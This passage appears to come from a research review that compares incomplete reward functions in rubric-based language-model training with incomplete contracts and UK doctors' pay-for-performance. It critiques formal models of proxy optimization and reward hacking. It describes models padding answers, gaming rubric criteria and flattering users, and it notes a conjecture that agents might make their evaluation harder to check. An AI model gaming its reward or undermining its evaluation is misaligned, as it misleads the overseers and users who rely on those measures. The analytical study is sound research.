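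A company on a fixed fee keeps everything it saves. If an effort of $e$ saves $c(e)$ and does damage worth $b(e)$, further cost-cutting benefits society only while $c'(e)-b'(e)$ exceeds 1, the cost of another unit of effort, but the company continues as long as $c'(e)$ exceeds 1. Suppose that replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones saves $100,000 a year and leads to violence that costs the public $150,000. If the contract specifies the number of guards but not their judgment, the company will make the change. A public manager needs the government's approval and keeps little of the saving, so has little reason to propose the change, but also little reason to look for harmless savings or real improvements. The case for public provision is therefore stronger where hidden cost-cutting does a lot of harm and innovation matters less.

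Padding in medical answers is more like the example of the guards than that of the teacher. A paragraph that earns another point for coverage also makes the answer longer and may contain a false claim, so the loss comes from the added paragraph itself rather than from effort being diverted elsewhere.

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when some parts of a deal are unenforceable, it can be best to leave other parts open even though a court could enforce them. Say a homeowner wants two rooms renovated and a builder makes $500 on each. Careful work on the first room costs the builder an extra $300, and the homeowner can see the difference but couldn't prove it in court. If the contract covers both rooms, the builder has no reason to spend the $300, because the second job is guaranteed. If it covers only the first, the homeowner can offer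 the second job only if the first was done carefully. The builder then spends $300 on careful work to earn another $500, and ends up $200 better off.

Leaving the second room open helps because the homeowner sees the quality of the work and can act on it. Deleting a criterion from a rubric does not help in this way if the judge still only adds up points. The nearest equivalent is to show the judge the list and ask for one overall mark, as in the ProRubric experiments.

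### A list of indicators for family doctors

In April 2004, the UK began one of the largest tests of paying professionals according to a written list of criteria. The Quality and Outcomes Framework made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on 146 indicators. Of these, 76 were clinical, and the rest covered organization and patient experience. A typical clinical indicator was whether a patient with diabetes had a recent blood pressure reading on file, or whether someone with heart disease had received a flu shot. A practice earned points according to the share of eligible patients for whom it met each indicator, usually up to 90%. In the second year, 1,050 points were available, each worth £125 to an average practice. Doctors could exclude patients for whom an indicator was unsuitable.

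The scheme was in effect a rubric for a medical practice, with weighted criteria, most of which checked whether something was present. Its designers made the list long partly to keep doctors from concentrating on too few things. The scheme started everywhere at once, without a pilot, so researchers have no practices outside it to use as a comparison.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, worked around this by using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They began with 428 accepted indicators of good care and dropped any whose evidence base or recording rules had changed substantially in the period. That left 42, of which the scheme paid for 23. For each one, they projected the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what actually happened. The differences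 below are in percentage points, and the two marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

| Type of care | Paid for? | Against trend, year 1 | Against trend, year 3 | Actual change from year 1 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and recording | yes | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Measurement and recording | no | +0.3* | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Prescribing | yes | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
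| Prescribing | no | −0.9* | −1.7 | +1.2 |

Care that the scheme paid for improved sharply at once and then leveled off. Unpaid care fell behind its earlier trend by the third year, but on average it did not get worse. For example, the scheme did not pay for blood glucose tests for patients with high blood pressure. The share of these patients with a test on file still rose from 46.0% in 2002–03 to 78.4% in 2006–07, though the earlier trend pointed to 91.4%. This slower improvement is a much milder outcome than the fall in concision and accuracy in rubric-trained medical answers.

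The size of even this slowdown depends on the projection, which extends a trend of three yearly figures four years into the future. Rapid improvement usually slows as rates approach 100%, with or without incentives. By the third year, six of the paid indicators were also below their projections, including cholesterol tests for patients with diabetes, 92.8% of whom had one. Doran and colleagues checked the method by predicting the last year before the incentives from the two years before it. The errors were small, but this tested the method only one year ahead. Replying to critics of *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, they agreed that a trial would have been better but argued that a time series was the best method available without a control group.

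Seven of the nine unpaid measurements fell significantly below trend, and all seven were blood tests, such as cholesterol, glucose and thyroid function. Of the other two, blood pressure in younger adults stayed on trend and weight in patients with osteoarthritis rose above it. A nurse can weigh a patient who has come in for something else, but a blood test needs a sample and a laboratory. In the terms of the multitask model, weighing a patient complements the paid work, while an extra blood test competes with it. Nine indicators are too few to establish that this explains the split.

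Doran and colleagues' figures give little support to their further suggestion that the scheme may have drawn attention away from patient safety, because it mostly paid doctors to do things and rarely to avoid them. Such an effect would closely parallel rubrics with few absence-based criteria. Six of the ten unpaid prescribing indicators concerned drugs that certain patients should not receive. By the third year, one of these was 0.3 points below trend, four showed no significant change, and avoiding antibiotics for coughs and similar infections was 8.2 points above trend. The larger shortfalls were in treatments that patients should have received, such as drugs for osteoporosis, at 12.8 points below trend. However, four of the six safety indicators were already above 95%, so they had little room to change.

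The easiest items gained the most from payment. Five of the six largest first-year increases were for recording whether a patient smokes, which takes one question. Some of that gain may be better record-keeping, since doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer. Disclaimers, which require no medical knowledge, similarly increased in a rubric-trained model's medical answers.

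### Seeing the same doctor

None of these indicators covers continuity of care, which means seeing the same doctor over time. Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, studied it with patient questionnaires from 42 representative practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Continuity was stable until the scheme began, then fell and stayed at the lower level. Patients' ratings of access to care and of how doctors treated them did not change significantly.

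The team also examined medical records for asthma, diabetes and heart disease. Quality of care improved faster for asthma and diabetes between 2003 and 2005, then improvement slowed for all three illnesses. By 2007, the quality of care not linked to incentive payments had declined for patients with asthma or heart disease. A decline is a stronger finding than a shortfall against trend, although this one comes from far fewer practices than Doran and colleagues studied.

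It is uncertain whether payment by indicator caused the drop in continuity. Practices were also under pressure to offer appointments quickly, and a patient who wants to be seen tomorrow often has to take whichever doctor is free. More practices were also running special clinics for chronic illnesses, but they may have done so in response to the indicators, in which case the clinics are one way the scheme affected continuity rather than a separate cause.

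Consultations may have changed in ways that no record captures. *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, published by PNHP, an American group that campaigns for public health insurance, quotes a later assessment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The assessment describes doctors who resented constant on-screen reminders to tick boxes and paid less attention to patients' own concerns. It concludes that clinical care probably improved, but that the effects were not compelling.

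### Studies that found spillovers or little harm

Paying doctors for some tasks can also improve their unpaid work. In *Record rewards*, Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2010) examined whether doctors at 315 Scottish practices recorded blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index and alcohol use for 391,323 patients aged 45 and over from 2000 to 2006. They found no obvious sign that practices had diverted effort from unpaid work, and some of that work improved greatly.

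The scheme paid for different items for different illnesses, which gave them a comparison within the same patients. For heart disease, it paid for blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, but not for weight or alcohol. These are the estimated effects on how often doctors recorded each kind of item:

| Patients | Item | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| With an illness on the list | paid | +19.9 |
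| With an illness on the list | unpaid but recommended by clinical guidelines | +10.9 |
| With an illness on the list | other unpaid | +5.0 |
| Without such an illness | paid | +5.3 |

The explanation is probably the same as for the osteoarthritis patients. Once a patient is in the room for a paid blood pressure check, asking about alcohol takes a few seconds. Many of these practices also used data-entry screens that prompted for the unpaid items. Counting the spillovers cut the scheme's estimated cost from about £50 per extra record to £25.

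There are three reasons for caution. Sutton and colleagues measured every effect against unpaid items in patients without a listed illness, so any neglect of those patients would look like a positive spillover to patients with one. Their data end in March 2006, which may be too early to show harm, since Doran and colleagues also found no overall harm to unpaid care in the first year. Finally, Healthcare Economist (2010), a blog, points out that the health service could still see the unpaid items, so doctors may have expected to be paid for them later, and quality that nobody could observe may have fallen. The guess about later payment is reasonable, since the government added a register of obese patients to the scheme in 2006.

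A smaller study, *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments* (Steel, Maisey and colleagues, 2007), found that the benefits were limited to the listed illnesses. Achievement on six paid indicators rose from 75% in 2003 to 91% in 2005, and achievement on fifteen unpaid indicators for the same illnesses rose from 53% to 64%. For illnesses outside the scheme, achievement went from 35% to 36%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

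In the United States, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied medical groups in California that the insurer PacifiCare began paying bonuses based on quality measures in 2002. A year later, a coalition of six insurers, which provided 60% of the groups' revenue, began paying bonuses too. PacifiCare's medical groups in the Pacific Northwest had no such bonuses, so they provide a proper comparison group. Compared with them, the Californian groups' rate of cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the coalition's first year and 6.0 in its second.

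Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was unpaid until 2004. It fell by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's program alone and by 5.3 in the coalition's first year. Mullen and colleagues had expected it to rise because the same computerized reminders could have covered both kinds of screening, but even adding a test to an existing system takes resources. Performance also fell on a measure that paid a little. Use of recommended antibiotics, for which only PacifiCare paid, dropped by about 3 points while the coalition paid roughly ten times as much for other measures. Overall, the team found neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption of care.

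Their model explains why bonuses can either raise or lower unpaid measures. Each measure depends on several underlying factors, such as good scheduling and the time doctors spend with patients. Suppose bonuses improve scheduling by 10 units and cut doctors' time by 3. An unpaid measure that depends 30% on scheduling and 70% on doctors' time rises by $3-2.1=0.9$. One that depends 20% on scheduling and 80% on doctors' time falls by $2-2.4=-0.4$. The same reasoning suggests why rubric training can raise scores on science questions while making answers less concise, since scores and concision depend on different things that training changes.

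### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete in the same way as contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. Even a simple agreement to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. They conclude that gaps in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a mistake.

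They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards. The right-hand column of the table gives examples from rubric training and related work, some of which fit more closely than others.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | The same, leading to side effects | An agent tidying a folder deletes the only copy of a password file |
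| Thinking through and drafting terms is costly | Engineering and design are costly | A language model writes seven or eight criteria per prompt |
| A court could not verify the term | No known method can train for it | Originality in fiction |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Viswanathan and colleagues add a requirement after early runs go wrong |
| A court will fill the gap later | A third party will fill it | A judge applies its own standards in giving an overall mark |
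| One side behaves strategically | Designers withhold information on purpose | Trip wires stay out of the reward so that training can't teach the model to avoid them |

They infer from the multitask model that a weaker reward for speed may make a self-driving car drive better overall, because a developer can easily reward it for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers merge. Another idea from contract theory is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent gains or loses with the whole enterprise. For an algorithm that tags photographs on a social network, that could mean a reward that also reflects advertising revenue, new users and bad publicity. Xia and colleagues did something similar when they added a preference model to their chat rubrics, since it broadly measured what people want from an answer.

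But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on the implied terms that courts and social norms add to every incomplete contract. They return to the robot that earns a reward for moving boxes and breaks a vase on the way. A human mover with a contract that mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. A mover who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or simply feel ashamed. Both sides know about the implied terms when they sign, and it is sensible to rely on an incomplete contract only because they share this knowledge.

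They think a robot would need to predict what the community around it would condemn in a given situation and count that as a penalty, rather than follow a programmed rule such as "never break vases". If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, most people would want the mover to ignore the vase, unless the vase was sacred to the patients. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because norms belong to a group. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, by Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), extends the argument to language models and gives verbose answers as one example of what an incomplete reward can produce. The researchers deliberately leave the technical methods to later work.

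### Where the comparison with contracts fails

The reward in training determines how a language model changes. It is not pay that the model could save or spend, so the risk term in the bonus formula has no counterpart. The standard remedies also have to be adapted. A teacher on a fixed wage still comes to work and prepares lessons, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, so the equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave the model as it was.

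Developers who use GRPO also can't weaken the incentive by cutting every reward to a tenth of its size, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. They have to stop training earlier, add other terms to the reward or penalize drift from the starting model (a KL penalty). In the ProRubric experiments, the strongest KL penalty protected appropriateness but eliminated most of the gain in coverage, which is the tradeoff Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

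A model doesn't get tired either, so scarce effort can't explain why its unlisted qualities decline. Some qualities conflict in the text itself. A doctor with more hours in the day could do both the paid and the unpaid tests, but no amount of computing power makes a 950-word answer as short as a 350-word one. In other cases, such as an explanation that must contain exactly five numbers, there is no conflict, and good and bad answers that comply earn the same reward. In the multitask model, an agent who is indifferent does what the principal would like, but models trained on constraints alone drifted toward whatever met the constraint most reliably. (A 2026 paper adapts the multitask model to AI.)

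The point about unpaid work applies better to AI training. A base model that already writes short, accurate answers is like the teacher who enjoys leading discussions, because both already do something good that new incentives could reduce. The same was true of the preference-trained version of Tülu 3, whose answers got worse when it was trained on constraints.

Norms protect unlisted qualities much more in a doctor's work than in a model's training. At most a quarter of a British doctor's income depended on the list, and professional standards, colleagues, the risk of a lawsuit and patients who could complain all stayed in place. When a model is trained with only a rubric reward and no KL penalty, the list determines every update. Today's language models, unlike a box-moving robot in 2018, have been trained on a great deal of text about what people expect. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation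 when it received the request alone, so it could work out the implied terms. But a reward that checks only the listed constraints doesn't penalize a model for breaking those terms.

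## Two mathematical models of a partial objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued informally that a reward with gaps can do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that such a reward must do harm under certain conditions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI and drew broader conclusions. In both models, listed and unlisted qualities compete for a limited resource. Most of the results depend on that competition, which doesn't always occur when language models are trained.

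### Four attributes and a list of two

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe each state of the world $s$ by $L$ attributes that people care about. Utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but so does $C(s)$, and the constraint $C(s)\le 0$ keeps people from having everything at once. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The designer can list only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. A robot then increases a proxy that rises with each listed attribute and ignores the others, until the proxy is as high as possible. In rubric training, the attributes would be qualities of the answers, and the robot would be the training process.

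According to Theorem 1, if this process settles, every unlisted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose it has settled with an unlisted attribute still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and creates slack in the constraint. The robot can use the slack to raise a listed attribute, which raises the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the process had not settled.

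Their example is a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designers list only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that every attribute has a floor of zero, the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the robot raises the two listed ones by equal amounts.

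| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of that gain, but near the end it reduces diversity by seven times the gain. Raising the proxy by the last 1%, from 14 to 14.14, eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

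People can be better off even when an unlisted attribute falls to its floor. With $J$ of the four attributes on the list, the final utility is $10\sqrt J$, or 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20 for $J$ from 1 to 4. A list of three raises utility from 16 to 17.3, even though the fourth attribute ends at zero.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives conditions for unlimited harm. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least $u$, disregarding the floors, is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either violates the constraint or has utility below $u$. Then for any proxy that omits an attribute, and for any $u$ however low, full optimization ends at a utility of $u$ or less, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Without compactness,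 the guarantee fails for some proxy and some path.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy value among those worth at least $u$. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and using the slack to raise a listed one, provided the floor is low enough. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends in a state worth less than $u$.

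Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the content recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but the example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Even if diversity could fall to −100, the robot would stop lowering it at zero, and utility would end at 14.1.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$. Utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. If $y$ cannot fall below zero, maximizing the proxy leaves utility at about 4.25. If $y$ can fall as low as −10, utility ends at about −5.7.

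Neth, a philosopher, uses this example to argue that the theorem establishes less than it seems to. With a floor of zero and a starting point of (2, 2), utility goes from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off with the incomplete proxy. Compactness also rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The training experiments use rating scales from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10, which have a lowest mark, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to quality as those ratings measure it.

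Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some unlisted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It requires only that states can be ranked from better to worse, and does not require losses to be unlimited.

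Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender with two listed attributes fails the condition, since a state with only well-being at zero can be worth 17.3, yet utility still ends below 16. A weaker check is enough here, because no feasible state with both unlisted attributes at zero is worth more than 14.1. Actual Balance is easy to believe for medical answers, since an answer with the lowest possible accuracy is worse than the base model's ordinary answer, however many listed facts it contains. But real training stops long before accuracy falls that low, and Theorem 1 gives no rate at which unlisted attributes fall.

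### Holding the rest constant, or revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies, additionally assuming that $U$ is concave, $C$ is convex and both are smooth. One is a robot that leaves the unlisted attributes unchanged, an idealized form of the impact penalties for agents. If the proxy is the true utility with the unlisted attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2).

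That prevents harm but may also prevent progress. In the recommender, diversity and well-being are each at 7 and together use 98 of the 100 units. The other two attributes are each at 1, and neither can rise unless the other falls, so utility stays at 16.

The other remedy is to revise the list as the robot works. Revision alone does not ensure safety, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone can react. The only safe policy is then to switch the robot off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which never chooses a state if another feasible state would score at least as high on the proxy while changing the attributes less.

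They also define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Theorem 3 shows that if the list contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises utility, as long as it stays close enough to where it started. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated revisions of the list, if the robot moves slowly enough between them. The guarantee ends when the top $J+1$ sensitivities are equal. In the recommender, listing revenue and engagement is the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, which is also where utility peaks.

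Combining the two remedies leads to the best state (Proposition 5). At each step, the designer lists the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant.

| Round | On the list | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5, 1, 5, 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

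Neth points out that this takes knowledge designers rarely have. They would need to measure every attribute at some point, and they would need the true utility function to calculate sensitivities. With all that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest policy of stopping when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears late or has another cause.

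The assumption of efficiency is doubtful for language models. One of the models that Yoon and colleagues trained began answering "config" instead of explaining a piece of code. Its reward on that prompt didn't change, so an efficient robot would have kept the explanation.

The data also suggest that most of the quality loss under the constraint-only reward was unnecessary for compliance. On prompts where a model failed the constraint check before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 with the constraint-only reward. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods turned different prompts into passes.

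### Dividing a budget of effort

Wang and Huang replace the constraint on states with a budget of effort. A task has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $q_i=g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns, and total effort can't exceed $B$. The designer values the result at $\sum_i w_iq_i$. The agent behaves as if it maximized a similar sum, $\sum_i\tilde w_iq_i$, with these effective weights:

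$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is on the list}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weight of quality $i$ in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent's behavior follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real goals.

In Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into unlisted qualities than is ideal, and the total value is below the best possible. Only the ratios between weights affect how the agent divides its effort, so we can divide every weight by $1-\lambda$. Each unlisted quality then has its true weight, and each listed one has its true weight plus $\lambda r_i/(1-\lambda)$. The evaluation therefore acts as a bonus on listed qualities alone, and with a fixed budget, the extra effort they receive has to come from the unlisted ones.

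For example, suppose there are four equally important qualities, two of them on the list, and all $w_i$ and $r_i$ equal 1. If returns follow a square root, $q_i=\sqrt{e_i}$, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. At $\lambda=0.5$, the effective weight is 1 for each listed quality and 0.5 for each unlisted one. The squares of the four weights add up to 2.5, so each unlisted quality gets $0.25/2.5=10\%$ of the effort.

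| $\lambda$ | Effort on each listed quality | Effort on each unlisted quality | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1 (limit) | 50% | 0% | 29% |

Value falls much less than effort because of diminishing returns. A tenth of the budget still produces 63% of the quality that a quarter would.

Proposition 1 compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the same agent before training, so it describes neglect but doesn't predict decline. A decline follows only if training raises $\lambda$ and the budget stays fixed. Suppose training raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 but also makes the agent more skilled, which acts like a larger budget. A budget increase of about 50% would be enough to maintain total value, but the unlisted qualities would need a twentyfold increase to stay at their previous level. The mathematical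 model has no term for added skill, which is usually the purpose of training.

Wang and Huang treat the budget as computation, which they would track through the agent's token use. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length, so this budget wasn't fixed. An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to testing the idea by halving the response limit, which made answers 42% shorter. If length were the budget, the square-root model would predict a drop of about 24% in every quality, but coverage fell by only about 5% and appropriateness rose slightly.

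The model also assumes that qualities are separable, meaning that each depends only on the effort spent on it. Conciseness isn't separable, because adding material for completeness makes an answer longer however much effort the AI puts into brevity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's cost function allows one task to make another harder, but this version leaves that out. Wang and Huang do discuss qualities that improve together, as when better reasoning helps both accuracy and coherence. They accept that this weakens the distortion but expect some of it to remain.

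### The distortion index

Wang and Huang's main practical proposal is the distortion index, $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, meant to show before deployment which qualities a model will overdo or neglect. A developer would estimate $w_i$ by asking experts or users, and $r_i$ by measuring how the reward responds to small changes in each quality. If human raters can't tell correct but unwelcome answers from wrong but pleasing ones, the reward overvalues pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery.

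The index is less informative about qualities left off the list, because it gives them all the same value, $1-\lambda$. It can't distinguish conciseness from safety, for example, although conciseness fell far more in the medical run with the strong judge. $\lambda$ is also hard to estimate. Wang and Huang would compare the agent's behavior with and without evaluation, but a model that never sees its rubric writes the same way whether or not a judge will score the answer.

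They also claim that a listed quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. That doesn't follow from the model. In the example with $\lambda=0.5$, lowering $r_i$ from 1 to 0.9 for both listed qualities reduces their index to 0.95, but each still gets 39% of the effort, well above the ideal 25%. The effort a quality gets depends on how its weight compares with the others, so a fixed threshold of 1 can't work. Using the index to rank qualities by effort also fails unless the designer values them all equally.

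A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), includes a different formula under the same name. Developers label each test with the qualities it covers, and the library calculates how well the whole set covers each one:

$$C_{\text{eff}}(d)=1-\prod_i(1-c_{id}),\qquad D(d)=1-\frac{C_{\text{eff}}(d)}{\max_{d'}C_{\text{eff}}(d')}$$

Here $c_{id}$ is how well test $i$ covers quality $d$. Two tests that each cover a quality at 0.3 give it a combined coverage of 0.51. If the best-covered quality has coverage of 0.9, the distortion for the first quality is 0.43. Neglected qualities have the highest distortion in this formula, whereas they have the lowest numbers in Wang and Huang's version. The formula contains neither the reward's weights nor the designer's, so it measures gaps in testing and doesn't predict where a model will shift its effort.

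### Whether more tools mean more reward hacking

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Fifty tools have up to 1,225 interacting pairs. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of qualities, the share it covers approaches zero. They conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage.

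The conclusion about coverage follows from the assumptions. The one about distortion relies on a claim that distortion always increases as coverage falls, which they attribute to Proposition 1, but that proposition contains no such result. With square-root returns, equal true weights and $r_i=w_i$, the loss of value first rises and then falls:

| Share of qualities on the list | Loss at $\lambda=0.5$ | Loss at $\lambda=0.9$ |
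|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 22.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.8% |

When very few qualities are listed, together they get only a small share of the total effort. At $\lambda=0.9$, a listed quality gets 100 times as much effort as an unlisted one, but if only one in a thousand is listed, the listed qualities together get about 9% of the total.

The result changes if the reward on each listed quality grows as coverage shrinks. Suppose 1% of qualities are listed, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and each listed quality has a reward weight of 100 instead of 1, so that the list has as much weight as all the true qualities together. The loss is then 80% instead of 0.5%. This setup may be closer to rubric training, where the reward has the same range however little the rubric covers. Wang and Huang's claim could be true of some systems, but their axioms don't establish it.

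Counting qualities also gives a poor estimate of the loss, because some matter far more than others. An agent with 50 tools might have 1,275 qualities to check, of which the evaluation covers 100. If all are equally important, the loss at $\lambda=0.9$ is 42%. If each of the 100 matters ten times as much as each of the others, and the reward reflects that, the loss is 4%. For a coding agent, a test for deleted files may be more valuable than hundreds of tests of how its tools interact.

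Wang and Huang argue that one overall judgment cannot cover everything, because a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. But a rubric's weighted total is also a single score, and so is the sum the agent maximizes in their own model. An overall score that weighted every quality correctly would cause no distortion. Xia and colleagues' chat experiments also count against the argument, because training on a general preference model gave a better Arena-Hard average than training on the standard rubric reward.

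A direct test would be easy to set up. Wang and Huang suggest giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring qualities outside the evaluation. They also conjecture, but say they have not proved, that beyond some level of capability an agent will start to make the evaluation itself less reliable, for instance by producing work that is harder to check. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are slight evidence against a steady trend of this kind, because with the weak medical judge, false credits rose about as much for the larger policies as for the small one.

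### A complete list with the wrong weights

A list can fail even if it names every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every such attribute but trade them off differently than people do. It assumes that the feasible states are bounded and considers the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. By Theorem 6.1, some such proxy drives utility down to $\eta$ or below exactly when some state on the frontier has utility $\eta$ or less.

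In the recommender, the frontier includes a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, worth 10 in all. Some complete proxy therefore leads there. Less extreme weights can also do damage:

| Weights in the proxy | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 9.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 12.8 |

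A complete list with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 does worse than a list that leaves out half the attributes but weights the rest equally. Getting the weights wrong by a factor of two loses only 5%. So adding a missing criterion helps little if its weight is far too low, which fits Xia and colleagues' finding that conciseness fell even though the rubrics included it.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two railroad switches and values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the one that makes the trains crash. With enough optimization, that one error determines the outcome. They prove that in a continuous world such a proxy always exists, no matter how small the allowed disagreement is. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can have the same weakness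 if it badly overrates a rare kind of answer that training then makes common.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that most natural proxies under a strict test would be fairly good. They recommend limiting how hard a system optimizes, for example by having it choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the best. The ProRubric team's imitation run, which raised appropriateness, also involved mild optimization, though imitation differs from reinforcement learning in other ways.

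### How the models compare with the experiments

The medical experiments fit the basic prediction fairly well. Completeness rose, while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness fell. Wang and Huang's model also allows for losses on listed criteria that carry too little weight. Absence-based criteria had little weight in the rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model met 49.6% of them, down from 51.6%, while it met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%.

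However, weight poorly predicts which listed criteria gain most. Specific statements had far more weight than safety disclaimers but gained much less. Wang and Huang's ranking assumes that all qualities are equally easy to produce, which isn't true of medical facts and disclaimers.

Diverted effort doesn't seem to explain the fall in factual correctness either. The errors seem to have increased only because the answers made more claims, whereas putting less effort into accuracy should have made a larger share of the claims false.

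The rise and fall of utility in the recommender example is also hard to find in the data. In the ProRubric team's runs, appropriateness had already dropped sharply by step 50, and the checkpoints show no earlier rise. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the weak judge, HealthBench scores rose and then fell. But with the strong judge and the same rubrics, they ended close to their peak, so judge errors explain the fall better than missing criteria do.

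Neither mathematical model accounts for unlisted qualities that improve. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an efficient robot never raises an unlisted attribute, because doing so would use resources without raising the proxy. But training on writing rubrics raised scores on held-out criteria, and training on medical and science rubrics improved results on multiple-choice science questions. CALIF raised compliance while quality stayed slightly above its starting level. The trained models evidently had room to improve on several qualities at once, and a single change in the policy can improve more than one of them.

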